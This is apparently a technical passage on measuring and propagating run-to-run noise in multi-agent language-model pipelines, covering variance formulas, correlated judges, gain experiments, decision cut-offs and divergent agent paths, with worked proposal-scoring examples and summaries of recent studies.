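Some scores are products of numbers rather than sums. One agent might estimate the probability that a project fails and another the loss if it does, and the pipeline multiplies the two to get the expected loss. For products, JCGM uses relative errors, meaning each number's SD divided by its mean. If the inputs are independent, the square of the product's relative error is approximately the sum of the squares of the inputs' relative errors.

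Suppose the probability is 0.30 with an SD of 0.03 (a relative error of 10%), and the loss is $500,000 with an SD of $100,000 (a relative error of 20%). The relative error of the product is √(0.10² + 0.20²), or about 22%, so the expected loss is $150,000 with an SD of about $34,000. Halving the error in the probability would only reduce the product's relative error to 21%, while halving the error in the loss would reduce it to 14%.

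This rule is also a local approximation. The exact formula for two independent factors adds the term 0.10² × 0.20², which is too small to matter here. Dividing by a number contributes the same relative error as multiplying by it, and squaring a number doubles its relative error. Correlation between the errors also changes the result. If the two errors always moved together in proportion, the relative error would be 30% for the product but only 10% for the ratio.

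Relative errors are unreliable when a number is close to zero. An estimated probability of 0.02 with an SD of 0.03 has a relative error of 150%, and dividing by it can produce very large values that no local error-propagation rule will predict.

### Averages of agents that read the same noisy number

If k outputs each have a variance of v and their noise is independent, their mean has a variance of v/k. Now suppose that each pair has a correlation of r, and so a covariance of rv. The mean gives every output a weight of 1/k, so the weighted-sum formula has k variance terms and k(k − 1) covariance terms, all divided by k²:

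Var(mean) = [kv + k(k − 1)rv]/k² = (v/k)[1 + (k − 1)r].

With r = 0, the variance of the average is v/k. With r = 1, it is v, so averaging doesn't help. For r between 0 and 1, the variance approaches rv as the number of agents grows. If r is 0.36, for example, adding agents can't reduce the SD below 60% of a single agent's.

Separate calls to a language model draw their tokens independently, even when the model and prompt are identical, unless the software reuses a random seed or returns one cached answer to several calls. The scores of three reviewers that read only the fixed text of a proposal therefore have a correlation of about zero across runs, even if the reviewers use the same model. If they also read a memo that another agent writes anew in each run, their scores vary together.

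The law of total covariance separates the two cases. The covariance of two outputs equals their average covariance with the shared input held fixed, plus the covariance of their average outputs as that input changes. Separate calls make the first part zero. If the agents read a number X with gains g₁ and g₂, the second part is g₁g₂Var(X). When all the agents have the same gain and own noise, the correlation is

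r = g²Var(X) / [g²Var(X) + s²],

which is the share of each output's variance that comes from the shared input. Putting this r into the formula for the mean gives

Var(mean) = g²Var(X) + s²/k.

Averaging the outputs of k agents divides the variance of their own noise by k but does not reduce the noise they inherit. If the agents' gains differ, the inherited variance is multiplied by the square of their average gain.

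Parks and Alharthi derive the same variance by splitting each agent's noise into a part that all agents share and a part of its own. JCGM recommends a similar approach for physical measurements. If two readings are corrected with the same thermometer, their errors are correlated, but treating the thermometer's calibration as a separate input removes the correlation between the remaining errors. In a pipeline, the memo is the shared source of error.

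The formula with X covers only the number that the agents share. A memo's wording may also change from run to run and move all the reviewers' scores, even when its number stays the same. In that case g²Var(X) may understate the shared noise. The engineer can instead estimate r directly by saving the reviewers' scores from many complete runs on one item and correlating them.

### The proposal example

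In the proposal-scoring pipeline, the researcher's SD of 6 gives a variance of 36. Each reviewer has a gain of 0.5 and an own-noise SD of 4, so one reviewer's score has a variance of 0.25 × 36 + 16 = 25, or an SD of 5 points. The researcher's noise accounts for 9 of that 25, so the correlation between any two reviewers' scores is 9/25 = 0.36.

The mean of the three scores has a variance of (25/3)(1 + 2 × 0.36) = 14.33. The chair applies a gain of 1 to this mean and adds its own noise with an SD of 2, which raises the variance by 4 to 18.33. The final score therefore has an SD of 4.28 points.

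| Source of noise | Calculation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 0.5² × 6² | 9.00 | 49% |
| Three reviewers | 4²/3 | 5.33 | 29% |
| Chair | 2² | 4.00 | 22% |
| Total | | 18.33 | 100% |

Treating the reviewers as independent gives a variance of 25/3 + 4 = 12.33 (SD 3.51), which is a third too low. That figure would be correct if each reviewer had its own researcher and read a separately sampled estimate.

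The mistake gets worse as the panel grows. With ten reviewers, the correct variance is 9 + 1.6 + 4 = 14.6, an SD of 3.8, but assuming independence gives 2.5 + 4 = 6.5, an SD of 2.5. Even with infinitely many reviewers, noise from the researcher and the chair would keep the SD at 3.6.

By the same arithmetic, halving the researcher's SD would reduce the final SD from 4.28 to 3.40. Halving every reviewer's SD instead would reduce it to 3.79, and halving the chair's would reduce it to 3.92.

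These predictions hold only if the invented gains and standard deviations are correct and constant. They also describe repeated runs on one proposal, so they leave out item variance and bias.

### Correlation across runs and correlation across items

Several studies apply the same formula to panels of judges, but with a different kind of correlation. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. Across 1,000 items, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. Dividing the number of judges, k, by 1 + (k − 1)r, where r is the average correlation, gives about 2.2. This is the number of independent judges whose average error rate would be equally precise.

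Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the same kind of correlation for judges that choose the better of two answers. It averaged 0.21 for ten judges built from five open-weight models with two prompts each, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. For three frontier models from different providers it was 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4, although those models were right more than 90% of the time.

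These correlations describe whether the judges get the same items wrong, and are calculated from one answer per judge on each of many items. The correlation in the proposal example comes from many runs on one item, and describes whether the reviewers' scores rise and fall together from run to run.

Two judges that give the same answers on every run, and are wrong on the same items, have an error correlation of 1 across items but no run-to-run noise. Kohli's main test is close to this case because all nine judges ran at temperature 0, where sampling adds little noise. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Rerunning the panel would probably not correct most of those verdicts, because they reflect biases that the models share.

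Wang applies the law of total covariance to two models that answer the same questions. The models' samples on any one question are independent, so all the covariance between their scores comes from differences between questions. A high correlation between their scores across questions is therefore not evidence of shared run-to-run noise.

Using the wrong correlation can cause errors in both directions. Kohli's judges answered separately from fixed texts, so any run-to-run noise should be independent from one judge to another. Putting 0.39 into the formula for the mean of nine judges would therefore overstate the mean's run-to-run variance about fourfold. Conversely, an engineer who finds no correlation across runs could wrongly conclude that nine judges provide nine independent opinions about the right answer.

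An experiment in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) shows both kinds of error in numerical estimates. A small language model read invented memos about companies' revenue and calculated the total from three figures, up to 32 times per memo. The revenue implied by the memos differed from the true revenue with an SD of 50 units. Averaging 32 readings of a memo instead of using one reduced the variance of the error only from 9,177 to 7,510. If the reading errors had been independent, it should have fallen from 7,627 to 2,678.

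On a separate set of memos, Bara estimated that the errors in two readings of the same memo had a correlation of 0.72 across memos. About 28% of the error variance therefore came from noise that changed from one reading to the next. Bara's figures imply that this part had an SD of about 38 units, which averaging 32 readings would cut to about 7. The remaining 72% came from errors that repeated in every reading, so it would not show up as run-to-run variance.

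Errors in the memos would not show up either, because the memos were fixed. But if an upstream agent wrote a new memo in every run, the memo's error would vary between runs and become shared noise for every agent that read it.

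## Measuring how strongly one agent's output moves the next

The proposal example uses an assumed gain of 0.5 for each reviewer. An engineer can measure a real agent's gain by changing the number the agent reads and recording how far its average output moves.

### The gain experiment

The experiment has five steps:

1. Save everything the receiving agent read in one run of the pipeline.
2. Make several copies of this input that differ only in the upstream number. The values should cover the range that the upstream agent produces when it runs repeatedly on that item.
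3. Call the receiving agent several times on each copy, including the unchanged one, with the pipeline's usual settings.
4. Calculate the mean output at each value and fit a straight line through the means. The slope is the gain.
5. Repeat the experiment on other items, because the gain may differ between them.

Suppose the researcher agent's estimate for one proposal is 70, with an own-noise SD of 6. An engineer changes the estimate in steps of 6 and calls a reviewer ten times at each value:

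| Estimate the reviewer reads | 58 | 64 | 70 | 76 | 82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of ten scores | 63.8 | 67.2 | 70.1 | 72.6 | 76.3 |

To get the slope, the engineer multiplies each mean by its estimate's distance from 70, adds the results, and divides by the sum of the squared distances:

(−12 × 63.8 − 6 × 67.2 + 6 × 72.6 + 12 × 76.3)/360 = 0.51.

The standard error of the slope is the reviewer's own-noise SD divided by the square root of 10 × 360, which is 4/60, or about 0.07. The true gain is therefore probably between 0.38 and 0.64. The inherited variance depends on the square of the gain, so even after 50 calls it could be anywhere from about 5 to 15 squared points.

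Doubling the distances between the values would halve the slope's standard error without extra runs. But if the upstream agent never returns such extreme numbers, the slope may not apply to its real noise. The five means should also lie close to a straight line, because otherwise a single gain cannot describe the agent over that range. The ten scores at each value also serve as a repeat test, and their spread shows whether the reviewer's own noise depends on the estimate.

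When a hand-off contains both a rating and text, changing only the rating measures the effect of the number alone. It can also make the hand-off contradict itself. If a memo praises a proposal and the engineer lowers only the rating, the reviewer may rely on the praise instead. To include the effect of the wording, the engineer can sample several complete memos from the upstream agent and call the reviewer repeatedly on each.

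### Experiments that alter a number

Estimates tend to move toward a previously mentioned number. Psychologists call this "anchoring", and tests for it in language models closely resemble a gain experiment. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, asked a model whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was higher or lower than a given number, then asked for the quantity itself. They collected 100 answers after a low number and 100 after a high one, and divided the difference between the two median answers by the difference between the two given numbers. Across 11 models, the average ratio ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.62 for Llama-3.2-1B.

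These figures are only a rough guide to an agent's gain in a pipeline, because a number in a question is not the same as another agent's estimate. The researchers also took absolute values, so chance differences between medians could not cancel out, and capped each result at 1.

In a second test, the same researchers mentioned an irrelevant number, such as a slot machine result, before a question. They compared 100 pairs of answers, each with one answer given after the number and one without it, and averaged the size of the relative differences. This average would be above zero even if the number had no effect, because two separately sampled answers often differ.

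A better control keeps the sentence but removes the number. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) replaced the slot-machine number with a string of X's of the same token length. It also calculated each average answer from the model's probabilities for a set of multiple-choice options, which eliminates sampling noise. Llama-3.1-8B's average answer moved down on 98 of 100 questions after a low number and up on 87 of 100 after a high one.

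In *ValueFlow*, the altered input came from other agents. One agent read five answers to questions about a value such as social power, and the researchers had biased some of the answers towards one extreme. A judge scored how strongly the agent's own answer and the five it read endorsed the value, from 0 to 10. Averaged over 56 values, the slope of the agent's score against the average score of the five answers was 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.41 for GPT-4o, 0.45 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 0.56 for Qwen3-8B and 0.61 for Gemma-3-27B. If the five answers count equally, the gain for each one is a fifth of the slope.

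The slope varied widely between values, even for the same model. The researchers chose three values with slopes of 0.98, 0.59 and 0.28 and altered the first layer of a system in which each layer of five agents reads the previous one. The resulting shift lasted through the layers for the value with the highest slope and faded quickly for the one with the lowest. Multiplying the shift by the slope at each layer predicts this pattern. After three layers, 94% of a shift would remain with a slope of 0.98, but only 2% with a slope of 0.28. An engineer who measures an agent's slope on one kind of question therefore cannot assume it holds for another.

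### Why ratios from ordinary logs can mislead

The logs of a pipeline already contain repeated runs in which the upstream number happened to differ. It is tempting to estimate the gain by dividing the downstream difference by the upstream one. But for two runs on the same item,

Y₁ − Y₂ = g(X₁ − X₂) + (e₁ − e₂),

where e₁ and e₂ are the deviations caused by the receiving agent's own noise. If the engineer ignores the signs and compares only the sizes of the differences, the own noise stays in the result.

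In the proposal example, the root-mean-square difference between two of the researcher's estimates is 6√2, or 8.5 points. For two of a reviewer's scores it is 5√2, or 7.1. The ratio is 0.83, although the gain is 0.5. If the reviewer ignored the estimate but had the same noise of its own, the ratio would still be 0.67. Averaging the ratios of individual pairs is worse, because dividing by the tiny difference between two almost identical upstream numbers produces a very large ratio.

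Logs can give the correct gain if the engineer keeps the signs and fits a line to repeated runs of one item. The second agent's own noise is unrelated to X, so it averages out. This works only if nothing else that affects Y varies with X. If both agents read the same noisy memo, for example, the slope will include the memo's direct effect on the second agent. Runs on different items also need separate baselines, because a strong proposal raises both the researcher's estimate and the reviewer's score. A gain experiment avoids these problems because the engineer sets X directly.

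### Distances between outputs in *QUIVER*

Nilayam and Nayak compare distances between outputs, so they had to use ratios without signs. Two categories have a distance of 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For two sets, the distance is the share of all their elements that appear in only one of them. For texts, it depends on how similar their meanings are, as measured by a separate model.

"Edge sensitivity" is the average ratio of downstream distance to upstream distance, over pairs of runs on the same input. The average excludes pairs with an upstream distance of 0.01 or less. A link with a sensitivity above 1 is an amplifier, and one below 1 is an absorber. A second measure, "occurrence-lift", is the probability that the downstream output differs when the upstream output differs, minus the probability that it differs when the upstream output is the same.

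For one enterprise assistant, they ran 500 inputs three times each at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. Its outputs still varied:

| Link | Mean ratio (edge sensitivity) | Median ratio | Occurrence-lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query rewriter to search | 1.13 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Query rewriter to planner | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Signal analysis to planner | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Search to planner | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
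| Search to answer writer | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Planner to answer writer | 1.07 | 0.54 | 0.14 |

The two links with means above 1 did not amplify most differences. Between 52% and 65% of their ratios were below 1, while 12% to 23% were above 1.5, with a maximum of about 7. Changing one word in a search query usually had a modest effect but sometimes brought up different documents, so an average near 1 describes neither case well.

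Edge sensitivity includes the receiving component's own noise, while occurrence-lift subtracts a base rate. The link from signal analysis to the planner has a high mean ratio of 0.86 but an occurrence-lift of only 0.04, which means the planner's output differed almost as often when the signal analysis had not changed. So much of the 0.86 probably comes from the planner's own noise or its other inputs.

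The paper's appendix allows a more direct check on a public system that answers questions in several steps. A model writes a search query, reads the passages it finds and then writes a second query. The edge sensitivity from the first query to the second was 3.23, high enough to count as a strong amplifier. But when the first query and its passages stayed the same, the second query still differed by an average distance of 0.280, compared with 0.312 over all pairs. Most of the apparent amplification therefore comes from the second query's own noise. The link from the first query to its passages had a sensitivity of 1.37, and own noise did not affect that ratio because the same query always returned the same passages.

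The sensitivity of 9.0 in their other enterprise assistant calls for similar caution, because the average distance for the component that reorders search results (0.538) was only three times that for the planning model (0.180). Pairs with small differences between plans must have pushed up the mean ratio.

Nilayam and Nayak also tested whether multiplying the sensitivities along a path gives the sensitivity measured from its start to its end. The product was 0.356 against a measured 0.366 from the query rewriter to the answer writer, and 0.916 against 0.879 from signal analysis to the answer writer. Both products are within about 4% of the measured values, but these are only two comparisons. The query rewriter also reaches the answer writer by three routes, with products of 0.356, 0.353 and 0.318, and the comparison used only the largest. Gains from separate routes add, which would give 1.03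 here. Logged ratios probably don't add because each one already includes differences that arrive by other routes.

An edge sensitivity therefore cannot replace g in the variance formula, but it shows which links to test with a gain experiment. The researchers did alter outputs directly in 3,183 further pairs of runs, mainly to study changes in the path the system takes. In some pairs the planned change matched the existing value, so these pairs served as controls.

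### How a shift fades along a chain

In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) measured how much of a deliberate shift in one agent's judgment remains after two hand-offs. Three agents judged in turn whether voters should recall a Taiwanese official. All three read the same official evidence, and the second and third also read the previous agent's judgment and reasons. Only the first agent read ten social-media comments, most of which favoured the recall. The researchers compared each chain with a matching chain without the comments, across 32 officials and nine combinations of models.

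On a scale from −1 to 1, the comments moved the first agent's judgment by 0.171, the second's by 0.105 and the third's by 0.078. Dividing each shift by the one before it gives a gain of 0.61 for the first hand-off and 0.74 for the second, or 0.46 for both together. If random noise in the first judgment shrank by the same factors, 0.46², or about 21%, of its variance would remain in the third judgment. The later agents would add their own noise.

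The 21% is a rough figure because the researchers injected the shift instead of sampling it. Comments against the recall moved the three judgments by −0.066, −0.058 and −0.047. By the same arithmetic, about half of the variance would remain, although the first shift was too small to distinguish reliably from zero. The prompt also told each agent to form its own judgment and use the previous one only for reference. An agent told to build on the earlier judgment would probably have a higher gain.

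Most of the influence came from the text. With the full hand-off, the second and third agents' judgments shifted by an average of 0.097 from what the same models concluded from the evidence alone. The shift was 0.067 when they received only the reasons and 0.021 when they received only the numerical judgment and a confidence value. The reasons could still state a conclusion in words, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the arguments from that of the verdict. But altering only the number in these hand-offs would have missed most of the influence.

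The gain may also depend on which models are paired. Hsu and colleagues studied hand-offs in which the incoming judgment differed from the one the receiver would have reached alone. The receiver adopted the incoming judgment in 76% of cases when the sender was the same model, and in 53% when it was a different model. Replacing either model is therefore a reason to measure the gain again.

### Numbers that agents copy or drop

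Agents sometimes copy a number exactly or leave it out, instead of changing their output in proportion to it. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) tracked wrong figures through a pipeline in which one agent extracted figures from company filings, a second analysed them, a third wrote a report and a fourth reviewed it. They altered 346 figures in the first agent's output, changing amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points.

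Without checks between the agents, the wrong figure appeared in 96.8% of cases at the first stage, 92.2% at the second, 65.9% at the third and 60.7% at the fourth. The first value is below 100% because the matching software could not handle some differences in units. The largest drop came when the third agent turned the analysis into prose.

These percentages count surviving figures and do not measure how much the conclusions changed. They can also miss numbers that an agent calculates from a wrong figure. In an example from the paper, the first agent reports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion, and the analyst calculates a rise of 8.3%. The correct figure gives a fall of about 4%.

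Copying and dropping also affect the variance calculation. Suppose an agent copies the upstream number in 61% of runs and returns 70 in the rest, so its gain is 0.61. If the upstream number has a mean of 70 and an SD of 6, the formula predicts an inherited variance of 0.61² × 36, or 13. In a repeat test with an input of exactly 70, the agent would return 70 every time and appear to have no noise of its own. But the actual variance of its output is 0.61 × 36, or 22. The problem is visible in the gain experiment because the outputs spread out as the input moves away from 70. An engineer should therefore plot the individual outputs as well as their means.

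### Whether several agents reduce the error

The averaging formula predicts that four independent agents will have half the noise of one. Parks and Alharthi compared this prediction with the errors of a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in three arrangements of agents on a task that updates a number in 12 steps. In the chain, one agent carried out each step. In the star, four agents proposed an answer at each step and a judge decided. In the mesh, four agents revised their answers after reading each other's, and the majority answer passed to the next step. Each arrangement ran 100 times at a temperature of 0.8.

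| | Chain | Star | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean total error over 12 steps | 2,094 | 1,184 | 1,241 |
| SD of the total error across trials | 843 | 952 | 950 |
| Mean difference in the final value after changing the input by 15 | 238 | 444 | 247 |

The star and mesh were more accurate on average than the chain, but no more repeatable. The chain's mean error was 1.77 times the star's and 1.69 times the mesh's, fairly close to the predicted factor of 2. If averaging had halved the noise, it would also have halved the SD across trials, to about 420, but the SD was 13% higher than in the chain.

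One possible reason is that the judge can work out its own answer and a majority vote selects one of the proposals, so neither arrangement calculates an average. Both can correct one agent's mistake but still pass on a mistake that several agents make, so some trials may go well and others badly.

The paper attributes the shortfall from 2 to a correlation between the agents' noise, which it puts at no more than about 0.06. However, its formula gives a ratio of √(4/(1 + 3r)) for four agents with correlation r. A ratio of 1.77 therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09, and 1.69 to about 0.13, while a correlation of 0.06 would give a ratio of 1.84. Even the corrected values are doubtful estimates of shared noise, because the formula assumes averaging and cannot explain the unchanged SD.

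The experiment in the last row of the table lacks pairs of runs with unchanged inputs, so its apparent gains of 16 to 30 don't isolate the effect of changing the input. When agents apply the task's rules correctly, the number settles between about 34 and 116, so two correct final values could differ by at most about 80. The measured differences averaged 238 to 444, so most of their size must come from the agents' mistakes. A valid estimate would subtract the mean final value of many runs with the original input from the mean of many runs with the changed one.

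### Estimates of inherited uncertainty

Other methods estimate how much uncertainty a step inherits, without measuring a gain. *UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) divides the uncertainty of each decision by a single agent into a part from the current step and a part from earlier decisions. It first describes these parts as the two terms of the law of total variance, but then estimates them with entropy and mutual information. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is, and mutual information measures how much knowing one choice reduces the unpredictability of another.

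Entropy does not depend on how far apart the possible numbers are. An agent that returns 70 or 71 with equal probability has the same entropy as one that returns 20 or 90, but the variances are 0.25 and 1,225. *UProp* also estimates inherited uncertainty only from how similar the alternative earlier decisions are to the one the agent took. The later step's output cancels out of the formula, so the step gets the same inherited uncertainty whether it ignores the earlier decision or follows it closely.

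Duan and colleagues designed the method to predict which answers are wrong. On a set of operating-system tasks, it ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a correct one about 77% of the time on average, compared with 75% for the best alternative.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, estimate the probability that each output in a multi-agent system is wrong. For an agent with one upstream source, the formula is

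r = 1 − (1 − u)(1 − ap),

where u is the probability that the agent makes its own error, p is the probability that the upstream output is wrong, and a is the probability that the agent accepts a wrong output. With u = 0.1, p = 0.3 and a = 0.8, the result is about 0.32. The calculation needs only one run, but it relies on the agent's own report of how far it accepted the upstream output. With several sources, it also assumes that their errors reach the agent independently, which may not hold if the sources all read the same faulty memo.

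This probability also differs from run-to-run variance, because an agent can return the same wrong number in every run, or vary between 68 and 72 and still be correct every time.

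## When a small difference changes the decision or the path

The linear rule applies only when a small change in a number leads to a small change in what follows, and in many pipelines it doesn't. A pass mark turns a score into a yes or a no, and a low confidence value can trigger another search, another round of review or a different agent. A one-point change then has a large effect if it crosses the cutoff and no effect otherwise.

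### Noise near a cut-off

Suppose the funder in the proposal example rejects every proposal with a final score below 70. The decision changes only at 70, so its slope at a score of 72 is zero, and the linear rule gives a variance of zero.

The correct variance depends on the probability of each outcome. Suppose an outcome has two possible values that differ by D, and it takes the higher one with probability p. Its mean is pD above the lower value. The outcome is therefore (1 − p)D above the mean with probability p, and pD below it with probability 1 − p:

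Variance = p(1 − p)²D² + (1 − p)p²D² = p(1 − p)D².

Suppose a proposal's scores average 72 across runs, with an SD of 4.28, and the cut-off for funding is 70. The cut-off is 2/4.28, or 0.47 SDs, below the average, so if the scores are roughly normal, about 32% of runs reject the proposal. For a grant of $100,000, the variance of the amount awarded is 0.32 × 0.68 × 100,000², which gives an SD of about $47,000. The probability that two independent runs reach different decisions is 2 × 0.32 × 0.68, or about 44%.

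The same score noise has very different effects on other proposals:

| Average score | Runs that reject | Pairs of runs that disagree | SD of the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 99% | 2% | $10,000 |
| 66 | 83% | 29% | $38,000 |
| 70 | 50% | 50% | $50,000 |
| 72 | 32% | 44% | $47,000 |
| 75 | 12% | 21% | $33,000 |
| 80 | 1% | 2% | $10,000 |

The decision varies most between runs when a proposal's average score is at the cut-off, and hardly at all when it is ten points away. Close to the cut-off, even a large reduction in score noise helps little. Halving the researcher agent's SD would lower the final SD to 3.40, but the system would still reject the proposal that averages 72 in 28% of runs. Reducing that to 5% would require a final SD of about 1.2. A proposal that averages exactly 70 has an even chance of rejection however small the noise is.

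A cut-off also changes how much of the variance each agent explains. The researcher accounts for 49% of the variance in the score but, for a proposal that averages 70, only 33% of the variance in the decision. The reviewers account for another 19% and the chair for 14%. The remaining third comes from combinations of the agents' noise, because a high estimate from the researcher changes the decision only if the other agents' noise has left the score close enough to 70.

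### Verdicts that change between runs

When a judge repeats its judgments, the verdicts that change are also concentrated near the cut-off. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a judge called Jev, which estimated the probability that an answer met a grading criterion, with a cut-off of 0.5 for the verdict. Jev was run five times over a set of graded chemistry answers. Only 4% to 36% of the answer-criterion pairs got the same probability every time, depending on the question's framing. But only about 3% of the pairs changed verdict under the two framings with published figures. Under every framing, every pair that changed verdict had an average probability within 0.1 of the cut-off.

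Moving the cut-off changes which items are unstable. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested five models of this kind by sending each the same 50 comparisons twice. Four models made the same choice both times in every comparison, and the fifth did so in 96% of them. According to the paper, results based on probability thresholds, such as routing cut-offs, carry some additional noise. For example, if a pipeline sends every comparison with a probability below 0.8 to a human, an item near 0.8 may go to a human on one run and not on the next, even though the model's choice stays the same.

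In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), researchers reran a judge without changing anything, and 21.2% of the outcomes for individual prompts changed. They had chosen two models whose published comparison was close to 50%, and they expect fewer changes for models that are further apart. The stable outcomes were on prompts where one model plainly won. The rate of changed verdicts therefore depends on the items being compared as well as on the judge.

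### Runs that take different paths

A cut-off in the middle of a pipeline can change which agents run. Nilayam and Nayak compared pairs of runs on the same input and recorded whether the two runs took different branches or called any component a different number of times.

| System | Pairs | Different path | Different number of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise assistant with a planning loop | 1,500 | 12.9% | 3.3% |
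| Enterprise assistant with a fast and a slow route | 24,693 | 25.1% | 23.7% |
| Question-answering chain without branches | 1,500 | 0% | 0% |

The zeros occur because the chain is designed to take the same five steps every time, but its outputs still varied between runs. The 25.1% comes from real user traffic, in which some questions occurred much more often than others. A question with 50 runs contributes 1,225 pairs, while one with three runs contributes only three pairs, so a few common questions may dominate the figure.

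The average distance between outputs can be small even when the system takes a different path. Nilayam and Nayak gave the first assistant's query rewriter different prompts, which changed the search results by an average distance of about 0.37 in cases near the boundary. The planner's output then changed by only about 0.01, but that change included a different category, and the category determined what the assistant did next.

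With the new prompts, 37.5% of pairs took different paths, compared with 12.9% in ordinary reruns. Nilayam and Nayak conclude that upstream changes cause changes of path. However, they ran this experiment on 115 inputs they chose for being near a boundary, so part of the increase may come from that selection.

They also define a "bifurcation threshold", the smallest distance between two of a component's outputs at which the path changes. In ordinary reruns, the planner's threshold was 0.102. Every other component's was 0, meaning the path sometimes changed even when that component's output was identical. For deliberate changes to the query rewriter, the threshold was about 0.25. This is an upper bound, because few tests involved distances below 0.4.

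These thresholds are not safe limits. A larger sample may have a smaller minimum distance, and one path change already occurred at a planner distance of 0.01, far below 0.102. When a hand-off contains a number, an engineer learns more from a gain experiment by also recording which branch each run takes. Suppose a planner orders a second search in nine of ten runs when it reads an estimate of 58, in five of ten at 70, and in one of ten at 82. This planner has no sharp cut-off, and at 70 it would still order a second search in about half of its runs even if the upstream noise disappeared. With a cut-off written in code, the count would drop from ten runs to none between two neighbouring values.

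### Where the runs of a search agent diverge

Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, studied a deployed assistant that answers questions about product documentation. Its agent decides what to search for, how many searches to run at once and when to stop. The researchers ran each of 739 questions ten times and checked whether the assistant retrieved the page containing the answer.

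It found the right page in 61.5% of all runs, with ten runs per question. It found the page in at least one run for 69.4% of the questions and in every run for 50.9%. The result therefore changed between runs for 18.5% of the questions, on which the success rate averaged about 57%. That share depends on the number of runs, because more runs can widen the gap between 69.4% and 50.9% but cannot narrow it.

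Ten answers to a question form 45 pairs. A judge found that the two answers were not equivalent in 8,092 pairs, about 24% of the total. For each of these pairs, Gupta and colleagues aligned the logs of the two runs and looked for the first step at which they differed:

| First difference between the runs | Share of divergent pairs |
|---|---|
| Retrieval (number, type or wording of searches) | 43.9% |
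| Text of the final answer only | 18.0% |
| Reasoning before or after a search | 17.0% |
| One run took more steps | 12.2% |
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Other | 3.0% |

The number of simultaneous searches in the first round alone accounted for 20.1%. In one example, the agent began with four searches in one run and three in another.

If both runs made the same number of searches, the software paired up their most similar queries and recorded a difference if the worst match scored below 0.40 on a word-overlap scale from 0 to 1. For reasoning, the cut-off was 0.45. Some pairs of runs passed the test at every step but had an overlap between 0.40 and 0.85 across all their queries. The researchers called this "subtle wording" and counted it as retrieval. These pairs make up 10.2% of the total, so without them retrieval's share would be 33.8%. The researchers did not test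 other cut-offs, and word overlap treats synonyms as different words.

The first difference also may not be the cause of the different answers. Two runs can use different numbers of searches, find the same pages, and then disagree because of a random draw in the final text. Gupta and colleagues set the equivalent pairs aside before this analysis, so their shares don't show how often the same early differences had no effect. To find out, they would need to compare how often each difference occurs in divergent and in equivalent pairs.

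In 185 pairs, the answers seriously contradicted each other even though the searches were practically the same. For example, one answer said users cannot reset a production sandbox, and the other said they can, with caution.

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested whether such differences affect correctness. Six models each performed 19 tasks ten times, using simulated tools that always gave the same result for the same request. When a model used almost the same tools in the same order each time it did a task, 90.2% of its runs were correct, compared with 61.2% otherwise. Variation in what the model entered into the tools, such as search terms or date formats, was not significantly related to correctness.

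This suggests that changes of path matter more than changes of wording, but the evidence is only a correlation. Vague tasks made the sequence of tools less consistent, and they may also be harder to get right. Yagubyan also found that 60% of first differences between runs occurred in the first two steps, which is less surprising given that even the hard tasks took only about three tool calls on average.

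### Two results from trading

Trading agents turn continuously changing prices into one of a few actions. In *AlphaForgeBench*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) had six models trade Bitcoin on daily data from 2025. Each day, a model chose to buy with all its money, sell everything or hold. Each model ran five times at temperature 0 and five times at 0.7.

One measure of performance was the Sharpe ratio, which divides a strategy's average return above a risk-free rate by the standard deviation of its returns. Grok 4.1 Fast's Sharpe ratios ranged from −2.11 to −0.70 over five runs at temperature 0, and its best run at temperature 0.7 reached +0.23. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model. On average, two of its runs at temperature 0 chose the same action on 88% of days, but its results still ranged from a gain of about 5% to a loss of about 20%.

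A few different actions can have such a large effect because they change what the portfolio holds afterward. If one run sells and another holds, one portfolio is in cash and the other in Bitcoin until a later trade makes their positions match again. Zhang and colleagues attribute the instability partly to converting continuous signals into discrete actions and partly to the models' lack of memory of their own trades, but they did not separate the two effects.

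In a second study, agents changed their actions even more often, but with no measurable harm. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) replayed situations saved from a live trading platform. In one test, they removed the option of doing nothing and gave each model the same 280 situations three times at a temperature of 0.6. Claude Fable 5 changed the asset or direction of its trade in 35% of the situations, and two Qwen3.7 models did so in about 90–95%.

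All three models chose at close to chance level, scoring between 0.486 and 0.508 on a scale where 0.5 means a random pick. In a larger replay of 416 situations, their average shortfall from the best achievable result was also nearly identical, at 2.63% to 2.64%. If no choice is better than another on average, replacing one with another does not lower the average result. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) reports a similar lack of skill, with trades that did no better than random stocks from the same sector.

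The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues measured how far the returns of individual runs spread, whereas Barton and colleagues measured the average quality of the choices. An agent may buy an asset that rises in one run and an asset that falls in another, which gives very different returns even if neither choice involved more skill. The replay also evaluated separate decisions in saved situations, so it could not show how a changed action would affect a portfolio over months. A skilled agent could lose money by changing a good choice.

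### How to detect a change of path

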